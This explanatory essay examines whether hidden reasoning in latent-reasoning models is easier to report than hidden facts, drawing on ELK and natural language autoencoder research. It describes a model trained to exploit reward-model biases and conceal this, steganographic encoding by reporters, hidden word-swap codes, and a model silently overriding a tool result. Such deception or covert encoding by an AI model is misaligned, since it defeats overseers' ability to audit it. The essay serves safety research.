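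Many entrants tried to favour translation by rewarding answers that are useful to another AI, most often for guessing the predictor's activations. An AI with limited computing power would struggle to work backwards from randomly chosen stories to the state behind them. ARC's first counterexample is steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text. A reporter could encode the activations in its choice of words. If developers limited the wording, it could encode them in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

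### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published a method very much like this in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to train a reporter without labels known to be correct. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both built from the one under study:

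- **The verbalizer** receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation in a few short paragraphs.
- **The reconstructor** reads the explanation, without access to h, and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns from the true activations, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

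- FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average.

A verbalizer that starts from scratch writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on guessed explanations, as a warm start. To produce the guesses, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on these guesses brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to how it was after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even while reconstruction improved.

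Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training, and then learned to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. Without access to the training data, AI auditors with an NLA discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

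Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting latent knowledge. The result is impressive because the NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents. But they built the NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The verbalizer may have identified a typical behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and filled in the motive from its own weights. The explanation is still useful to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it doesn't show that the motive was in the activations at that moment. However, explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the reward model, which suggests that the explanations depend at least partly on the activations.

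Another of their cases is closer to a report of reasoning. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates which internal features influence an output, supported this account.

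### False claims in the explanations

NLA explanations often invent details. For example, when Claude read a text about Korean historical records, an explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

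They don't know exactly where the false claims come from. The verbalizer could draw its own conclusions, as an activation oracle could, and they acknowledge that the guessed explanations introduce unknown biases. They think it less likely that the reward for reconstruction directly encourages the verbalizer to make things up, because the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, cast doubt on this. They trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe and found that invention increased as reconstruction improved. Their index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75%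 of the claims. The explanations still contained a great deal of correct information, since a language model that read only them could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates with 97% to 99% accuracy.

These figures are for claims about the text the model was reading, because researchers can check those. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about how a model reached its answer.

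### Whether good reconstruction rules out a shortcut

Reconstruction rules out some bad reporters. If a verbalizer described every multiplication in the same general words, the reconstructor could not distinguish 47 × 25 from 48 × 25. But an explanation only has to lead the reconstructor to the right vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires it to have any connection in meaning with the activation.

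Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that scoring a text by reconstruction tests whether it identifies an internal state, but not whether it describes what that state does. In their example, a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each would score them equally. Only the first phrase shows how Texas entered the reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, whose explanations could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

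A reporter of reasoning could easily exploit this. Suppose it explains the division case as "48 × 25, by tens and units, 1000 + 200". A reconstructor built from the reasoner could take the question from this text, do the calculation in the reasoner's own way, and produce a state that contains 12. The false steps needn't make the reconstruction less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that a verbalizer could succeed by repeating its input, but say that theirs can't do so fully because the texts can be longer than the 500 tokens available for an explanation. That limit wouldn't prevent a reporter from repeating a multiplication problem, which takes only a few tokens.

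Repeating the question isn't enough if the reasoner sometimes solves the same question in different ways. The explanation has to indicate which method was used, but it can do so in the wrong words. If the verbalizer consistently swapped the words "split" and "divided", the reconstructor could learn this code and recover every state. To test for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a consistent swap of "split" and "divided" would survive all three changes. A reconstructor that hadn't trained alongside this verbalizer would be more likely to expose the swap, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of a co-trained reconstructor with those of an independent one.

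The warm start makes a swap like that unlikely because the verbalizer begins with words in their ordinary meanings. But it encourages the more familiar error of imitating something close to a human simulator. Claude wrote the guessed explanations from the text, without seeing any activations, so they describe what an informed reader would expect a model to be thinking. The verbalizer begins by imitating these explanations, and the penalty on its writing discourages it from moving far from them. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility, so reconstruction doesn't determine which words the verbalizer uses.

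Lek and colleagues try to improve the training objective. Their Flow-NLA rewards an explanation for helping a model remove noise from an activation, which can give credit for partial information that ordinary reconstruction ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If an explanation rules out up and down, the best single guess is still zero, the average of left and right, so ordinary reconstruction gives the explanation no reward. A report that narrows a reasoner's method to two possibilities could also go unrewarded. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but they warn that it may still reward unsupported wording.

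NLAs also make a better check possible. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's state. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. Developers could similarly change "12" to "13" in a report on 48 × 25 and see whether the reasoner answers 1300, without finding where it represents the 12. Šekrst and Geld object that such edits show only that a word identifies a state with some effect on the output. In this case, though, the size of the effect is also evidence, because only the division account predicts 1300.

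### Describing the evaluator during training

Harris, Corra and colleagues (August 2026) return to labels and try to make use of bad ones in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which was partly motivated by ELK. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, so the model learns how its answers should depend on who is judging them. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator and hope the model gives the answers that evaluator would want.

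In one experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters learned from political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with that slant. When the researchers then asked for unbiased articles, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. (The original Llama, which had seen none of the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.)

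In the other experiment, a Qwen model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's stated suggestibility. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used 0. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in the other three.

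Both results show that models can learn to use the descriptions, but neither tests the hard case in ELK, where every evaluator in training would miss the same thing. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative slants in the training data. In the addition task, the correct answer earned more than flattery whenever s was below 1, which was about half the time. Neither experiment involved asking a model how it had reached an answer.

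The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in 2022, in which increasingly careful evaluators label the data and a tag on each label shows which evaluator produced it. Its counterexample is a model that learns to imitate the process behind the labels for each tag. Given a tag that this process could never have produced, the model may do anything. For a reporter of reasoning, "this evaluator knows every step the reasoner took" would be such a tag, and the reporter might respond with a more thorough textbook solution.

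Evaluators should probably differ in what they know about the reasoner instead of in how good they are at mathematics. One could see only the question and the answer, another could also see numbers decoded from the latent thoughts, and a third could see the results of replacing those numbers. If the labels for some multiples of 4 changed from "split" to "divided" as the evidence improved, the reporter would at least have examples in which the expected account was wrong.

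## Whether hidden reasoning is easier to report than hidden facts about the world

Hidden reasoning may be easier to report than a hidden fact such as where the diamond is, because developers can experiment on a reasoner and show an evaluator the result. It is much harder to find someone who knows more about a theft that nobody saw. But people also have ways of finding out about diamonds that don't work for reasoning.

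### Saving, repeating and changing a run

While a reasoner works on 48 × 25, developers can save its hidden states. They can then repeat the run and get the same states, or change one state and see what follows, whereas nobody can rerun the night of a burglary with the guard standing somewhere else. Six latent thoughts of 2,560 numbers each come to 15,360 numbers, which fit in a small file. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which of the six thoughts to replace, so trying them all on 1,000 problems takes 64,000 runs, which is practical for a small model. With 100 latent thoughts, there would be about 10³⁰ ways, too many to try.

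An experiment on the reasoner's states can settle whether the answer depended on the 12, because the question is about those states. The SmartVault's developers could also save and change the predictor's states, but those states are only evidence about the diamond, and changing them doesn't move it.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, ran experiments like this on Coconut and CODI models with up to eight billion parameters. Turning an early latent thought towards a vector associated with the answer changed 21.5% of the models' answers. A small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7%, and inserting the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for inserting another problem's written reasoning.

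Chang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts carry transferable plans. The 2.5% makes that hard to accept. The edits do show that developers can steer these models, but not what the developers changed. An edit calculated to raise the probability of an answer will work on any vector the answer depends on, whether or not that vector holds a reasoning step that people could name.

### Visible numbers with unknown meanings

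Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The drone sends both feeds to a human, who has all the same data but can't interpret the lidar's cloud of points. The drone may therefore have a much better idea of the size and shape of nearby objects. Latent thoughts are like the lidar feed. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about a looped model whose thought about hacking some websites would look something like (0.4, 0.1, 5, 0.443, …), continuing for thousands of numbers.

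Complete access could still help a great deal in the long run. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who give us the program that simulates our universe, enough computing power to run it, and a way to watch ourselves in the output. We might then match the program's parts to familiar objects in a few years, whereas working out its rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands. The right match might be obvious once we found it, but the researchers don't want to rely on this until they can describe how people would recognise it.

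Developers can also misread what part of a model represents. Christiano and colleagues consider a neuron that seems to represent a diamond being in the room but actually represents a human believing it is there. They suggest that the neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the difference. Similarly, a reasoner could represent both the solution a reader expects and the values it actually uses.

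Even when every part of a state is readable, a direct translator can be more complicated than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain changes in these counts with objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The predictor models individual cells, so a direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each object. As the patterns get larger, this description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while a description of how people expect the objects to behave grows more slowly.

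### What access changes in the impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as a limit on training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. The two main premises of Theorem 5.2 are that the training method does not favour any agent over another if both perform perfectly in training, and that the evaluator would make mistakes outside training.

Access to hidden states can remove the first premise, because a penalty on how a reporter computes its answers can favour one reporter over another. Christiano and colleagues had already written that using information beyond behaviour seems necessary. But the penalty may not favour the translator. If it is the same for both reporters, the theorem still applies, and if it is lower for the human simulator, it makes the problem worse by favouring the simulator.

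The second premise remains as long as people can't work out everything the states imply. Let x be the question, ŷ the printed answer, s the latent thoughts and Y the method the reasoner used. Access changes the evaluator's best guess like this:

- Without the states: the y with the highest P(Y = y | x, ŷ)
- With the states: the y with the highest P(Y = y | x, ŷ, s)

If s settles which method the reasoner used, a perfect evaluator would never be wrong, and the theorem would no longer apply. Friedl and colleagues do give their evaluator a correct model of the world, but they call this assumption overly optimistic. A real developer looking at 15,360 numbers is in the same position as the human with the lidar feed. (They don't discuss access to hidden states in connection with the theorem, though they suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback in future work.)

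So far, the same is true of the SmartVault's predictor. Reasoning has an advantage because developers can answer some questions about it by experiment, such as whether the answer would have been 1300 with 13 in place of 12, and use the results as labels instead of guessing. But they need a report most when they don't know which experiment to run. If they can run the right one on the case they care about, they hardly need a report.

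### Latent thoughts that come from text

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so their latent thoughts may stay close to human concepts. To test this, Chang and colleagues averaged the latent thoughts they had matched to each written step. They then trained a linear map from these averages to the hidden states of a model that wrote the step out. The map raised the cosine similarity between the averages and the hidden states by 0.61, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. When they scored words directly against the averages, the top word was right 38% of the time.

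The latent thoughts have been described as compressed, faithful encodings of the written steps. The word scores give that description some support, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. Hidden states at the ends of written steps probably share many features, and a map that learned only those shared features would already raise the similarity.

This advantage comes from the training data and isn't specific to reasoning, since a language model also learned its facts about diamonds and burglars from human text. The SmartVault's predictor learned from video, so it should be compared with a reasoner that never saw a written solution. Future reasoners may come closer to that if developers train them mainly on whether their answers are correct, because such training doesn't directly reward keeping latent thoughts close to text.

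### Steps that have to reach the answer

An account of reasoning has parts that must fit together, unlike a single claim such as "The diamond is safe." A report that the reasoner turned 48 into 13 and then multiplied by 100 to get 1200 is wrong, because 13 × 100 is 1300. Developers can check each step against the one before and reject any report that doesn't lead to the printed answer.

The states may also show the order in which things happened. Chang and colleagues trained a function to give each state a lower score than the one before it, from the end of the question to the start of the answer. The scores fell at every step in 99% of cases, which they interpret as an orderly descent towards the solution. But a function that only detected each state's position in the sequence would do just as well, without showing that any step followed from the last.

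Many possible accounts still meet the requirement to reach the answer. There are 24 ways to split 48 into two positive whole numbers, and multiplying both parts by 25 and adding the results always gives 1200. There are also four ways to write 48 as a product of two smaller numbers, including the reasoner's own 4 × 12, and someone could calculate 50 × 25 − 2 × 25 instead. That makes 29 sound accounts of one easy calculation, compared with two possible answers to whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The requirement can also count against a true account, because if the reasoner wrongly got 1200 for 50 × 25, an accurate report would contain a step that doesn't follow.

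A lucky guess is less likely when there are many possible accounts. A reporter that guesses about the diamond is right half the time if the cases are evenly balanced, but one that picks at random from 29 methods is right about 3% of the time. If a reporter named several different unusual methods and experiments confirmed them, that would be strong evidence that it was translating. Correctly naming the standard method would be much weaker evidence, since shortcut reporters choose it every time.

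### Whether latent thoughts are harder to fake

The notes on iter.ca suggest that unfaithful reasoning is much harder in latent thoughts than in writing. Models have considerable control over the reasoning they write. Claude, for instance, will think in capital letters if asked. A latent thought has no readable version for a model to adjust, so "there's only the thought". Latent reasoning also packs more information into each vector, which makes it harder to spread one idea thinly over a long text.

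This is a reason to prefer latent reasoning to written reasoning, but it doesn't make reasoning easier to report than facts, because the predictor's representation of the diamond has no readable version either. The argument also applies only to the thoughts themselves, since a shortcut reporter can give a false account of genuine latent thoughts.

Developers could also destroy this advantage by rewarding the reasoner for reports that graders like, since that training might change its latent thoughts too. The author gives no experimental evidence that latent thoughts are harder to fake, and still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse for safety.

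### Later events

Hidden facts about the world often become observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use this as an example of a hidden variable becoming observable. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief puts a fake screen in front of a vault's camera, and the screen rips long after he has left with the diamond. Anyone who had labelled the diamond safe could then correct the label.

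Nothing like this happens with 48 × 25, because both methods give the same answer. A wrong label for the method could stay in the training data indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model knew something, including that the fact has observable effects people roughly understand. The choice between two methods that give the same answer has no such effect outside the machine.

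Other problems can still reveal a method, as 50 × 25 does with division. Developers can also keep the saved states and examine them years later with better tools. But somebody has to decide to do this, whereas physical evidence such as a ripped screen is hard to ignore. Facts about the world keep this advantage in ordinary cases, which supply the training labels, but lose it in the hardest ELK cases, where the thief never leaves a clue.

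### A cheap and expected story

A human simulator in the SmartVault may not have to learn from scratch how people think. Christiano and colleagues note that the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour. If developers train the reporter and the predictor together, the reporter seems almost certain to reuse that model.

A reporter built from a language model can produce the expected story even more easily, because the model has already learned how people write out solutions. According to Astral Codex Ten, such models have also learned from people thinking aloud as they try one approach, reject it and try another.

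Training a reporter to match reference traces does very little to teach it to read the latent thoughts when it can predict the trace from the question alone. Suppose a language model that has never been trained as a reporter sees only the question and gives the standard solution a probability of 0.9. If that solution is the reference trace, the model's loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, so reading the latent thoughts can't reduce the loss by more than that.

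Now suppose developers hide the question, and the probability drops to 0.001. The loss rises to 6.9, so the reporter has a strong reason to read the latent thoughts. But once it has recovered "48 × 25" from them, the loss is back to 0.1. More than 98% of the possible improvement comes from finding out what the problem was, and less than 2% from finding out how the reasoner solved it. (The probabilities are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the standard solution is easy to guess from the problem.)

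The account of the reasoning that people expect isn't always easy to produce. If nobody has published a solution to a problem, a reporter may have to solve the problem before it can write a convincing account, unless it can read the answer and work backwards.

Christiano and colleagues say they don't want the reporter to learn quickly by sharing weights with the predictor, even though it may need much more data without them. They also doubt that preventing reuse would be enough, because a reporter could learn to model people on its own. Developers of a reasoning reporter could start with a language model that had never seen a worked solution. This would make it harder for the model to write the standard story, but describing the reasoner's real steps would be just as difficult as before.

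### Inferring that someone tampered with the camera

Some questions are about both reasoning and the world. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor reasons in latent thoughts, and someone asks it, "Did you infer that the camera was tampered with?" Whether anyone tampered with the camera is a fact about the vault, but whether the predictor inferred it is a fact about the predictor. The two can differ:

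- The camera works properly, but the predictor wrongly concludes that someone tampered with it. The correct answer is yes.
- Someone has tampered with the camera, but the predictor expects the usual picture out of habit. The correct answer is no.
- Someone has tampered with the camera, and the prompt says so. The correct answer is no, because the predictor didn't have to infer it.

A reporter that simply said whether anyone had tampered with the camera would get all three wrong.

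Christiano and colleagues don't expect learned reasoning to need special techniques. They consider a system that makes logical deductions and argue that each deduction works much like an update in a Bayes net, so a direct translator could learn what the system's internal language means. If so, the latent thoughts are part of the state that the reporter already has to translate.

They see a complication when a model also decides how to think. It might choose which calculations to carry out on an internal scratch pad, and those calculations might accumulate separate knowledge. Latent thoughts could serve as such a scratch pad. A calculation might then represent the tampering even though the part of the model that chose it did not. Developers would have two smaller ELK problems instead of one, and the answer to "Did you infer it?" would depend on which part they were asking about.

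Suppose the reporter answers yes and adds a trace: "Command 212 connects the screen to a recording, so the picture will show a diamond whatever happens in the room." The trace makes the answer more convincing, but an invented trace would agree with the answer too. If accurate reporters and reporters that invent traces both give a coherent trace 95% of the time, seeing a coherent trace doesn't change the odds that the reporter is accurate.

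But this trace may be useful mainly because it replaces a question people can't check with smaller ones they can. An engineer can find out what command 212 does. Developers can remove the command from the plan and see whether the predictor now forecasts an empty pedestal. If such a check succeeds for 90% of accurate traces and 10% of invented ones, one success multiplies by nine the odds that the reporter is accurate. The trace itself still has to be translated, and it becomes evidence about the predictor's beliefs only when someone tests it.

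A trace is much less useful when the answer is no, because "I found no sign of tampering" doesn't give an engineer a command to look up. To confirm that answer, developers would have to show that nothing in the model's states represents tampering. A human simulator also gives the same answer when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

### The two tasks compared

Hidden reasoning is easier to report than hidden facts about the world mainly when developers run experiments on the model doing the reasoning. When they have only reference traces, reasoning is probably harder to report than an ordinary fact about the world, because the expected account of it is so easy to produce and no later evidence corrects that account.

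| Consideration | Effect on reporting reasoning | What it depends on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can save, repeat and change a run | Easier | Knowing which states to change and what the change means | Strong that changes affect answers, weaker that they identify steps |
| Latent thoughts may stay close to text | Easier | Training on written solutions | Fair for arithmetic in small models, poor for logic puzzles |
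| Steps have to reach the answer | Slightly easier | The reasoner making few mistakes | Weak, because standard solutions also pass |
| Latent thoughts are hard to fake | Little or none | Not rewarding the reasoner for reports that graders like | An untested argument, mainly about written reasoning |
| No later event exposes a false account | Harder | Whether developers keep the states and test other problems | A good argument without measurements |
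| The expected story is cheap | Harder | How easily the problem gives away the standard solution | Fairly good but indirect |
| Many sound accounts fit one answer | Harder to label, but lucky guesses are rarer | Experiments that can tell the methods apart | Clear for simple arithmetic, unmeasured elsewhere |
| A trace accompanies an answer about the world | Makes the answer easier to check | The trace mentioning things people can test | Untested |
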